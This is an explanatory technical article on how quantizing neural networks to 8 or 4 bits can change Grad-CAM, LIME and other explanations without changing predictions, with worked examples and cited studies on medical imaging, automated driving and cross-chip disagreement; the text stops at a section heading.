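# Can explanations of quantized AI models be trusted in medicine and automated driving?

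## What are quantization and model explanations, and why do high-stakes systems use both?

Quantization makes a neural network smaller and faster by storing its numbers less precisely. A network computes its output from weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and activations, the intermediate values each layer passes to the next for a given input. Developers usually train networks in 32-bit or 16-bit floating point, which can represent very fine differences. Quantization replaces those numbers with integers that use fewer bits, most often 8 or 4 (INT8 and INT4).

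A model explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. It can be a heatmap marking the regions of a chest X-ray that led a model to detect pneumonia, or a language model's written reason for its own answer.

Medicine and automated driving have reasons to use both quantization and explanations. Quantization is useful because the computer in a portable scanner or a car has little memory and power to spare. Explanations are useful because the people responsible for the computer's output want reasons to believe it. Developers mostly judge a quantized model by its accuracy, but its explanations can change even when its accuracy does not. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) found this in several image classifiers in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*.

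### How quantization works

The most common scheme lays an evenly spaced grid over a range of real numbers and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. In its simplest, symmetric form:

$$q = \text{clip}(\text{round}(w/s)), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

Here $w$ is the original weight, $s$ is the step (the distance between neighbouring grid points) and $q$ is the integer that the file stores. Clipping replaces any integer beyond the end of the allowed range with the end value. Multiplying $q$ by the step gives $\hat{w}$, the weight that the network now effectively uses. Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020), in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, use the integers from −127 to 127 in 8 bits; the same rule gives −7 to 7 in 4 bits. (Their $s$ is the inverse of the step, so they multiply by it where the formula above divides.)

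Take a layer whose weights run from −1.27 to 1.27, and in it a weight of 0.337:

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Step $s$ | 1.27 / 127 = 0.01 | 1.27 / 7 ≈ 0.181 |
| $w/s$ | 33.7 | about 1.86 |
| Stored integer $q$ | 34 | 2 |
| Restored weight $\hat{w}$ | 0.34 | about 0.363 |
| Error | 0.003 | about 0.026 |

The error is below 1% of the weight with 8 bits and nearly 8% with 4 bits. Using 4 bits also makes different weights identical. Every weight between about 0.272 and 0.454 becomes 0.363, and every weight between about -0.09 and 0.09 becomes zero.

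Choosing the range requires a compromise. If the layer also held a single weight of 5.08, widening the range to include it would make the 8-bit step four times as large and round every other weight more coarsely. Keeping the range at ±1.27 would clip the outlier to 1.27. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), written at the chip maker Qualcomm, describes this as a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error, which is at most half a step. Wu and colleagues compare several ways to choose the range, from keeping the largest value to deliberately clipping, for example, the largest 1%.

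The formula can include an integer offset, the zero-point, which lets the grid cover a lopsided range and suits activations that are never negative. It can also use a separate step for each output channel of a layer, which fits the weights more closely than one step for the whole layer. *Up or Down?* (2020) showed that rounding to the nearest grid point is not the best rule for a finished model, and introduced a method that uses a small amount of unlabelled data to decide which way to round. Two 4-bit copies of the same network can therefore contain different weights, and there is no reason to assume that their explanations agree.

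Developers can quantize a model during or after training. Post-training quantization converts a finished model without retraining it, often using a small calibration dataset to set the ranges. Quantization-aware training simulates rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. This requires labelled data and more computing, and is useful mainly at low bit widths; Nagel and colleagues judge post-training quantization sufficient for 8 bits in most cases. Wu and colleagues kept 8-bit accuracy within 1% of the original on every vision, speech and language network they studied, though some, including MobileNets, a family of small networks designed for phones, needed more than plain conversion. They report that Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, found that MobileNets did not regain their original accuracy in 8 bits without quantization-aware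 training.

The two quantization methods raise somewhat different concerns for explanations. Post-training quantization produces an approximate copy of the original model. Quantization-aware training continues to change the weights, so the model may learn to rely on different features of the input.

Developers also choose what to quantize. Weight-only quantization leaves the activations in floating point and saves mostly memory. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) describe it as the most widely adopted form of post-training quantization for language models, where moving data in and out of memory is typically the bottleneck. If the activations are also converted to integers, the processor can multiply in integer arithmetic. Nagel and colleagues estimate that going from 32 to 8 bits reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation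 for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. But activations depend on the input, so the developer estimates their ranges from the calibration data. A scan unlike anything in that data can produce values outside those ranges, which the deployed model clips.

### Why the model runs on the machine itself

Many hospitals cannot or will not avoid all this by sending their images to a large model in a data centre. *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, a review by Nguyen and Hy (2026), gives several reasons. Medical images are hard to anonymise, and the review cites studies in which facial reconstruction and recognition techniques identified people from MRI scans with up to 83% accuracy. In robot-assisted surgery or bedside ultrasound, a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can harm the patient, and no network connection guarantees an answer within that time. Many rural hospitals also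 lack high-end processors, fast connections or even stable electricity.

Quantization matters most where the machine has to be small or cheap, since a rich hospital could meet the privacy and delay concerns with a large server on site. *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) reports shrinking an image classifier from 35.34 to 5.76 megabytes, while validation accuracy went from 82.20% to 82.37%. The experiment used 16-bit floating point, which by itself only halves the size; the rest of the reduction came from removing parts needed only in training and from other optimizations. *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) applies both post-training quantization and quantization-aware training to medical images, with remote clinics in mind. *Preserving Privacy, Increasing Accessibility, and Reducing Cost*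 (2025), on a model that writes medical notes on the user's own device, cites evidence that memory limits language models on older phones more than processing power does.

Nagel and colleagues list self-driving cars, drones and phones among the devices with strict limits on computing time or power. A car must also be able to decide whether to brake when it has no network signal, such as in a tunnel.

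### How explanation methods work

Most explanations of image models are attribution maps. In *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi write such a map as $M = \Phi(f, x)$, where the method $\Phi$ takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ and returns one score for each part of the input. The map depends on the model as well as the image, so changing $f$ may change $M$ even when the patient's scan is the same.

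Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, devised the heatmap method of that name for convolutional networks. Such a network slides small filters over an image and produces feature maps, grids of activations that record how strongly each filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM usually works with the last convolutional layer. It first finds how much each feature map $A^k$ matters to the score $y^c$ of a class $c$, by averaging the gradient (the rate at which the score would change with the activation) over all $Z$ positions:

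$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Then it adds up the feature maps with these weights and discards everything negative, which is what the function ReLU does:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 for "pneumonia". Where their activations are 2 and 1, the heatmap value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, and the heatmap shows zero. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because these probably belong to other classes. The map has only 14 by 14 cells in their example networks. Software stretches it over the full scan, so it looks smooth but has much less resolution than the scan.

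LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the model as a black box and study how its answers vary around one input. For an image, LIME proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
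4. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original.
5. Fit a simple linear model that predicts those outputs from which patches are present, and allow it only a limited number of patches.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the patch pushed the output towards the class. LIME fits a linear model $g$ to keep the sum of $\pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ small over the altered copies, where $f(z)$ is the real model's output for a copy, $z'$ is the list of patches present in it and $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness to the original. For text or patient records, words or symptoms replace the patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a flu prediction, where sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against.

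Because LIME needs only a model's outputs, an engineer can apply it to the deployed model, with the exact file, runtime software and hardware in use. It can be slow, taking about ten minutes for one image on a large 2016 network. Each run also draws different random copies of the image, so a second run can give a somewhat different map for the same model and image. An engineer comparing two models can attribute a difference between their maps to the models only if it exceeds this variation.

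*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients, which sums the model's gradients along a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the input pixels, keeping the total the same throughout. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) compare this to a conservation law. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the method on tissue images, colouring pixels red where they favour a class and blue where they contradict it.

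Self-explanations are text that a language model generates to explain its own answer. Wang and colleagues study two kinds, reasons in ordinary language and counterfactual examples, which are minimally edited inputs meant to change the answer. The model produces this text the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and attribution drift

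Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility and should separate them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

Suppose a full-precision model and its 4-bit copy both label a chest X-ray as pneumonia. The full-precision model's heatmap covers a cloudy patch in the lung, but the 4-bit model's heatmap covers the metal letter that marks left or right at the edge of the film. This difference between the heatmaps is called attribution drift. Here it is large even though there is no prediction flip, which would require the models to give different answers. A radiologist would find the second heatmap implausible, but it may still be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model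 relies on. If erasing the letter makes the 4-bit model's pneumonia score collapse, the heatmap is accurate and the model should not be in use. If the 4-bit model relied on the letter but its heatmap still covered the cloudy patch, there would be no drift and the heatmap would look plausible, but it would mislead a radiologist about the reason for the diagnosis.

A sign-language experiment, though not medical, shows that a neat-looking explanation can be less faithful to the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 test images. The variant drew compact maps around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps were broader. When the network received only the region that each map marked, its confidence fell by an average of 97.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% for Grad-CAM. Part of that gap surely arises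 because a smaller region leaves less of the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues also object to tests of this kind in general, because a score may drop simply because the network has never seen such an unnatural image. Still, the network evidently used more of the hand than the compact maps marked.

Drift is easier to measure. Chung and colleagues compute the similarity between the full-precision map and the quantized one, for instance as a correlation across pixels. The further the similarity falls below 1, the greater the drift. They call this similarity "fidelity", which is an unfortunate name because it measures agreement with the full-precision map, and that map may itself explain the full-precision model poorly.

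### Three questions, and who asks them

An explanation from a quantized model therefore raises three separate questions: whether it matches the original model's explanation, whether it reflects how the deployed model works, and whether it helps a person decide.

Answering the question about matching may not settle the one about the deployed model. It would if two models made the same predictions if and only if they reasoned in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind much research. A change in the explanation without a change in the prediction would then show that the explanation method was at fault. But the assumption is doubtful for quantized models, which may well reach the same prediction as the original in a different way. Under a stricter condition from Sundararajan and colleagues, a method must give identical attributions for two networks whose outputs are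 equal on all inputs. Quantized models rarely meet that condition because they usually agree with the original on the top label but produce different scores, so a good method may explain them differently. Rabbi and colleagues arrive at the same choice of whether an explanation should reflect the original model or the compressed one in use.

Helpfulness is a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility, and Sun (2026) calls it utility in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when it highlights punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately explain the model's reasoning. A trial in which doctors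 do better with heatmaps would therefore not show whether the heatmaps are faithful.

How much each question matters depends on who is reading the explanation. A clinician has one patient and a few minutes, and uses the explanation to accept or overrule a single output. The explanation needs to help with that decision, but its help is unreliable if the map is unfaithful, because the clinician may take a well-placed highlight as confirmation of a finding that the model based on something else.

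Developers use explanations to find faults in models and to choose between them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy but relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". A model trained on medical data can similarly rely on patient ID numbers. After quantizing a model, a developer can check with little effort for drift, meaning changes in the model's explanations. Drift shows where to look for a problem, but only a faithfulness test can establish whether the new explanation misrepresents the model.

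An accident investigator who wants to know what a car's software responded to in the seconds before a crash needs an explanation that is faithful to the deployed model. An explanation computed afterwards on the full-precision version may describe different causes. Regulators use explanations as evidence that a product works as its maker claims, under legal duties that vary by field and country. If the maker gathered that evidence before quantization, the regulator needs either evidence that the explanations still hold for the quantized model or new explanations computed on it.

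## How can quantization change the explanation but not the prediction?

A classifier's prediction depends only on whether a score is above zero, or on which class has the highest score. An attribution map has a separate number for every part of the input. Rounding the weights can change those numbers considerably without changing the prediction, even in a model with only three weights.

### A model with three weights

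For example, a linear model might multiply three input features by the weights (0.34, 0.26, 0.08), add the products and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. The input is (1, 1.4, 1). Each product is one feature's contribution, and Integrated Gradients returns these same values for this model if the neutral input is all zeros. Quantization then rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.2, a deliberately coarse step.

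| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 | | |
| Original contribution | 0.34 | **0.364** | 0.08 | 0.784 | yes |
| Rounded weight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| New contribution | **0.4** | 0.28 | 0 | 0.68 | yes |

The answer stays "yes", but the largest contribution moves from feature 2 to feature 1, and feature 3 drops out altogether.

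The total would have had to fall by 0.784 to turn "yes" into "no", whereas features 1 and 2 were only 0.024 apart, so a small error could change the ranking much more easily than the answer. The three contributions changed by +0.06, −0.084 and −0.08. These errors partly cancelled in the total, which fell by only 0.104, but a map shows each one separately.

A finer grid changes the contributions less. With 8 bits, the step is 0.34/127 and the contributions match the originals to three decimal places. With 4 bits, the step is 0.34/7 and features 1 and 2 happen to tie at exactly 0.34.

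The new explanation in this example correctly reflects the change in the model. The rounded model depends most on feature 1, because setting that feature to zero lowers the score by 0.4, while setting feature 2 to zero lowers it by 0.28. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses a similar linear model to argue that an explanation method should be sensitive to a model's parameters, because they encode what the model has learned. By that standard, a method that still ranked feature 2 first by contribution would be faulty.

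Whether drift appears also depends on the explanation method. The plain gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. Feature 1 has the largest weight before and after rounding, so a gradient map would show the same ranking both times. Both methods are right, since the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature and the product measures how much the feature contributed.

### How different can two models with the same answers be?

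In principle, there is no limit to how much a model's explanation can change while its predictions stay the same. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that for any classifier with two classes there is another that gives every input the same label but has almost entirely unrelated gradients. They start with any other bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function, and divide the input space into regions where the original classifier gives one label. In each region, they add a positive or negative constant to the function to make its sign match the label. Adding a constant does not affect a gradient, so the new classifier keeps the gradients of the unrelated function except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the boundaries between regions.

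Nobody would build such a classifier, and the theorem does not show how large the difference is in practice. Black and colleagues also compared real networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in one training example. On a dataset for predicting credit risk, models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. Those networks were trained separately, whereas a quantized model starts from the original's weights. It should therefore usually stay much closer to the original, but matching labels do not guarantee this.

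### What rounding does inside a deep network

Unlike the linear model, many deep networks pass the value of each unit through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so a unit is either on or off for a given input. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) describes how the whole network behaves as one linear function of its input, with stable derivatives, as long as the pattern of on and off units stays fixed. When a unit switches, the network behaves as a different linear function.

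Suppose a unit computes ReLU(0.54$x_1$ − 0.46$x_2$) for the input (1, 1.1). Its input to the ReLU is 0.54 − 0.506 = 0.034, so the unit is barely on. Rounding both weights to the nearest 0.1 changes this value to 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, which switches the unit off. The unit's output falls by only 0.034, which will seldom affect the prediction. But its gradient with respect to $x_1$ drops from 0.54 to zero, so any path from $x_1$ to the score through this unit no longer contributes to a gradient-based map.

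Small changes in the weights therefore need not cause proportionally small changes in the gradients. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) makes this point about training gradients and identifies the same switching of units as the cause. Attribution methods use gradients with respect to the input or a feature map, but these also depend on which units are active. Quantization changes all of a layer's weights at once, so it can switch off many barely active units together.

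Methods that do not use gradients can be unstable too. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added slight random noise to images of handwritten digits. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn. This is only indirect evidence about quantization, because the noise was added to the input, not the weights, and some of LIME's variation may come from its own random sampling.

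#### How errors pass through layers

Each quantized layer also receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives an upper limit on the error that can build up in a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input:

$$\|\hat{h}_L - h_L\| \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varepsilon_\ell \prod_{m=\ell+1}^{L} (1 + K_m)$$

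The left side is the distance between the quantized and the original activations after the last block, $L$. On the right, $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest new error from block $\ell$, and $K_m$ is the largest factor by which block $m$ can magnify a difference in its input. The 1 is there because a residual block also carries its input forward unchanged.

Suppose there are three blocks, each with a new error of 0.01 and a $K$ of 0.5. The error from the third block stays at 0.01. The error from the second passes through one more block and can grow to 0.015, and the error from the first passes through two and can grow to 0.0225. Earlier errors can grow more because they pass through more blocks.

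This is a worst case, and measurements on language models show that trained networks often do better. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) split the error after each block of several Qwen3 models into a part inherited from earlier blocks and a part introduced by the block itself. The inherited part dominated at every depth. In the middle layers, the smaller models kept amplifying it, while the larger ones mostly kept it the same size or slightly reduced it.

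Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, found that the blocks of Qwen3-32B partly cancel the errors they inherit from earlier blocks, which limits the error at the end of the network. When the researchers rounded the model's weights to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. In a copy of the network with random weights, rounding was about as precise for each weight, but the final internal error was 5.5 times as large. When they artificially removed the cancellation in the middle half of the trained network (blocks 17 to 48 of 64), the relative error at the end nearly tripled.

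Even so, the quantized model's final internal state pointed about 12.5 degrees away from the original model's. A language model's score for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, depends on the angle between the internal state and a fixed vector for that token. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a rotation in an arbitrary direction barely changes the angle to any one vector, so the answers mostly stayed the same. The angles changed by 0.16 degrees on average, nearly 80 times less than the rotation itself, and the scores of the highest-ranked tokens were the most stable. The top-ranked token still changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text.

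Chen and colleagues' result suggests why explanations may be more vulnerable to quantization than answers, although the study did not compute explanations. Most of the rotation barely affects the final scores, but a method that reads internal activations directly is exposed to all of it.

#### Why the top class survives

The top class changes only if the error exceeds the gap between the two best scores, and that gap is usually large. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, trained small classifiers on seven sets of medical images using quantization-aware training, then converted 210 of them into files that multiply in 8-bit integers. The conversion changed 240 of 964,920 predictions. In all 240 cases, the gap in the source model was at most twice the largest error in any score. This must hold, because two scores that each move by at most some amount can close a gap of at most twice that amount.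 The largest score error was 0.0002 for the median image and at most about 0.0145 for 99% of images, so only predictions with a very small gap could change.

Language models behave similarly. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) compared two versions of the same 8-bit language model at 16,384 positions in text. When a position where the top token changed was paired at random with one where it did not, the gap was smaller at the changed position about 94% of the time.

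Attribution maps have no comparable threshold. Every pixel has a score, and pixels with neighbouring ranks may have almost equal scores, as features 1 and 2 did in the three-weight model. The prediction for an input far from any decision boundary is safe, but some ReLU units may still be close to switching on or off for that input.

### Where in the network does the damage start?

Chung and colleagues looked for the layers responsible. They tested three image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, on 500 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Starting from the input, they quantized each network to 4 bits one layer at a time, keeping the earlier layers at 4 bits. After each step they recomputed the attribution maps with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, and compared them with the full-precision maps. They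 also measured the activation error, the typical difference between the quantized and full-precision networks' activations at the layer just quantized.

Chung and colleagues found no direct relationship between the size of the activation error and the damage to the maps, although they had expected the maps to deteriorate most where the error was largest. The activation error grew most in the deeper layers of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 and in the middle layers of VGG-16, but the maps suffered most from smaller errors that began in the early layers. Early errors pass through more of the network, as in the bound above. Early layers also respond to edges and textures at particular places, so a change there may have a more direct effect on which pixels matter. Chung and colleagues did not test either reason, but they propose keeping the early layers at higher precision.

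*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) offers some independent evidence that explanations are sensitive to changes in the first layer. The study added random noise to the first layer of networks trained on credit data, at levels that left accuracy roughly constant, and combined the explanations of the noisy copies. With about 20 copies, a score for the agreement of explanations rose from around 0.62 to 0.74. Combining the explanations would have made no difference if the noise had not changed them. However, the networks were small and not quantized.

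The order in which Chung and colleagues quantized the layers weakens their conclusion. They always quantized the early layers first, when the map was still identical to the original and its similarity could fall the most. The map had already changed by the time they reached the deep layers. Quantizing a single layer while keeping all the others at full precision would separate the effect of a layer's position from the effect of when it was quantized.

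Layer-wise relevance propagation was the most stable of the three methods under quantization, but stability alone does not prove that a method is good. A method that drew the same map for every network would be perfectly stable and useless. Recommending relevance propagation for quantized models would also require evidence that its maps change when the model's reasoning changes.

This short workshop paper describes its analysis as preliminary. It shows the similarity scores only as curves and gives no numbers for accuracy or prediction flips, so some of the maps may have changed because the 4-bit network was giving a different answer. It also states that quantized models focus more on irrelevant parts of the image, but it supports this with selected example images, not with a measurement against marked objects.

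### Explaining the wrong model

So far, the explanation has changed because the model did. An explanation can also be wrong because it was computed on a model other than the one in use. This mistake is easy to make with quantized models, because the most popular explanation methods need gradients and rounding leaves no usable ones.

Suppose a network rounds its activations to the nearest 0.1. An activation of 0.337 becomes 0.3, and so does one of 0.338. Nudging the input slightly has no effect at all until the activation reaches 0.35, where the output suddenly jumps. The rounded activation is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, and its slope $q'$ is zero on every step. The chain rule multiplies slopes along the path from the output $y$ back to the input $x$ through the activation $a$:

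$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial q(a)} \cdot q'(a) \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

When $q'(a) = 0$, the whole product is zero. If every path from the input passes through such a step, the gradient map is blank. Integrated Gradients also fails because it sums gradients that are all zero.

The problem arises only when the model quantizes its activations. If it quantizes only its weights, the rounded weights are fixed numbers and the input still passes through smooth or piecewise linear operations, so the gradients are exact. Rabbi and colleagues quantized only the weights, so their Grad-CAM maps do not have this problem.

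Quantization-aware training has the same problem with zero slopes, and the standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) defines this method as rounding as usual when computing the output, but replacing $q'$ with 1 when computing the gradient, as though no rounding had taken place.

The resulting "gradient" is not the gradient of the quantized model or of its training loss. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) proved that, for a simple two-layer network with random Gaussian inputs, a well-chosen estimator points downhill on average, so following it reduces the expected loss. That justifies using the estimator for training, where many rough steps can still lead to a good result. But an attribution map is a single computation on a single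 input, and it needs the right proportions between pixels, which the proof does not cover.

Quantization clips activations that fall outside a fixed range, so making a clipped activation slightly larger has no effect on the deployed model's output. An estimator with a slope of 1 everywhere would still credit the pixels that contributed to that activation, unless the software makes an exception for clipped values. This error matters most for unusual inputs.

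The quantized operators in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, support only the forward pass, from input to output, according to the library's documentation. A developer therefore cannot simply run Grad-CAM on the converted model. PyTorch also offers "fake quantization", which rounds values to the low-precision grid but does all computation in floating point. Developers use it for quantization-aware training, and they can also use a fake-quantized copy of the model to compute explanations.

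An engineer has three options. The easiest is to run the gradient method on the original full-precision model, but this explains a different set of weights. In the three-weight example, it would rank feature 2 as the largest contribution, although feature 1 contributed most in the deployed model. A fake-quantized copy has the same weights as the deployed model and nearly the same output, but its gradients are estimates. Perturbation methods such as LIME and occlusion need only the integer model's outputs, so zero slopes do not affect them.

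Angelakis ran Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on the differentiable source model because the integer version could not provide gradients. The study left out layer-wise relevance propagation because nobody had derived rules for the model's custom quantized layers. The classifiers also had a built-in map of the evidence for a class at each patch of the image. This map needs no gradients, so Angelakis could compare it between the source model and the integer version.

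On 3,600 pairs of maps, the average cosine similarity was 0.99996, where 1 means identical proportions. This measure is lenient, since replacing all of a model's weights with random ones still left a similarity of 0.963. The overlap between the most important 10% of patches is a stricter test. It averaged 0.969 between the source and the integer version, compared with 0.109 for random weights, which is about the level expected by chance. In this case, the floating-point copy was a very good stand-in for the deployed model.

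That source model already simulated the rounding, so the result does not apply to an ordinary full-precision original. The comparison also used only the built-in map, so it does not show that gradient maps from the copy are faithful to the integer version.

Perturbation methods can be fast enough for this purpose, although run times are longer on larger networks. On the small source model, occlusion took 81 milliseconds per image, compared with 623 for Integrated Gradients and 21 for Grad-CAM.

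### The same file on different chips

Even the exact quantized file does not fully determine the deployed model. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, a study from the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 image classifier on several processors. The file and its quantization steps stayed the same, but the integer kernel, the low-level routine that carries out the multiplications, differed between processors. Shin counted how many of 1,000 images received the same top class on both processors in a pair.

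| Pair of processors | Same integer kernel | Same INT8 answer, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 CPU | yes | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M-Nano CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 CPU | no | 965 |
| i.MX8M-Nano CPU and Intel Core i9 CPU | no | 961 |
| Jetson AGX Orin GPU and its own CPU | no | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 CPU and Intel Core i9 CPU | no | 958 |

Every one of these pairs agreed on all 1,000 images when running the 32-bit floating-point version of the network. Accuracy barely reflected the disagreements, because a changed answer can correct an error as well as cause one. The Jetson's GPU and CPU disagreed on 39 images, but their accuracies, 76.2% and 75.0%, differed by only 1.2 percentage points.

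Integers can cause more disagreement than floating-point numbers, even though computers add integers exactly. In Chen's experiments on a single graphics card, both kernels got identical integer sums, but they then had to multiply each sum by two step sizes and round the result. One kernel may multiply by the step sizes in turn while another combines them first, so the rounded results can differ. Within a single layer, the outputs never differed by more than the smallest amount that their number format can represent. Yet when two kernels ran the same language model on 64 prompts, they never generated the same text for any prompt.

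Shin attributes the disagreements between processors to this same step. The disagreements in the two pairs with the Intel chip may have a further cause. Chen points out that on Intel processors without certain newer instructions, a common software library adds products through a 16-bit intermediate value that can hit its upper limit, so the sums may be inexact. Shin's Intel chip lacks those instructions, although it ran a different library.

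There is no easy fix so far. Chen made the two kernels agree by restricting the step sizes to powers of two, which makes the multiplication exact. When Shin tried this on the Raspberry Pi and the Intel chip, agreement fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the step sizes were rounded. Apparently, the coarser choice of steps enlarged the existing differences.

A disagreement on about 4% of images is far more than the 0.025% that Angelakis found when converting a simulated model into an integer one. This could be because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and thus more close calls, ResNet-50 has many more layers, and Angelakis's model kept much of its computation in floating point. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that a large classifier on another chip would disagree as rarely.

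Shin tested one device of each kind, and the software versions varied between devices. The versions are unlikely to have caused the disagreement, because the floating-point model agreed perfectly across devices, and the Jetson and Raspberry Pi CPUs agreed perfectly in INT8 despite running different versions. It is not known how often other networks would disagree.

The study measured only predictions, so any claim about explanations is an inference. For the 35 to 42 images on which two processors disagree, a heatmap computed on one processor explains an answer that the other did not give. For the remaining images, the answers match but the activations may differ slightly, and nobody has measured whether the heatmaps differ too. The differences are probably small for most images, but a unit close to switching could behave differently on the two processors.

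Some hardware changes the model much more. When Shin submitted the same kind of quantized file to a Qualcomm accelerator, the accelerator's software ignored the step sizes in the file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. The file still worked correctly on an ordinary processor, so a developer who checked only the heatmaps from a workstation would have seen nothing wrong.

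## How much do heatmaps of image models change, and do they become less faithful?

Quantization changes the heatmaps of some image models only slightly and those of others almost completely. In the most detailed comparison so far, by Rabbi and colleagues, one network's heatmaps were nearly identical after 8-bit quantization, while some of another's had little in common with the originals. Randomness in one of the explanation methods may account for part of the change. Tests of faithfulness gave mostly similar scores before and after quantization, but very different heatmaps can get the same score on these tests.

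### How to compare two heatmaps

Rabbi and colleagues use three measures of similarity. The Pearson correlation shows whether two maps rise and fall together from pixel to pixel:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two maps' values at pixel $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. A correlation of 1 means the maps have the same pattern, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A negative value means one map tends to be bright where the other is dark.

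The structural similarity index (SSIM) also takes brightness and contrast into account:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\bar{x}\bar{y} + C_1}{\bar{x}^2 + \bar{y}^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\,\text{cov}(x,y) + C_2}{\text{var}(x) + \text{var}(y) + C_2}$$

The first fraction compares the maps' averages. The second compares their variances with their covariance, which measures how much the maps vary together. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. If every value in a map halves, its correlation with the original is still 1, but its SSIM falls to about 0.64. A map that marks the same places as the original can therefore have a low SSIM because it is fainter.

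The top-20% overlap compares only the fifth of pixels with the highest importance scores in each map. It is the number of pixels in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

Two unrelated maps that each mark a random 20% of the pixels have an overlap of about 0.11. They share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the image and together cover 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%, which gives 4/36. For real photographs, the overlap between unrelated maps may be higher, since the object is often in the middle and even unrelated networks may highlight it. An overlap of 0.5 means that the maps share two thirds of their top pixels, not half.

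### Five networks at 8 and 4 bits

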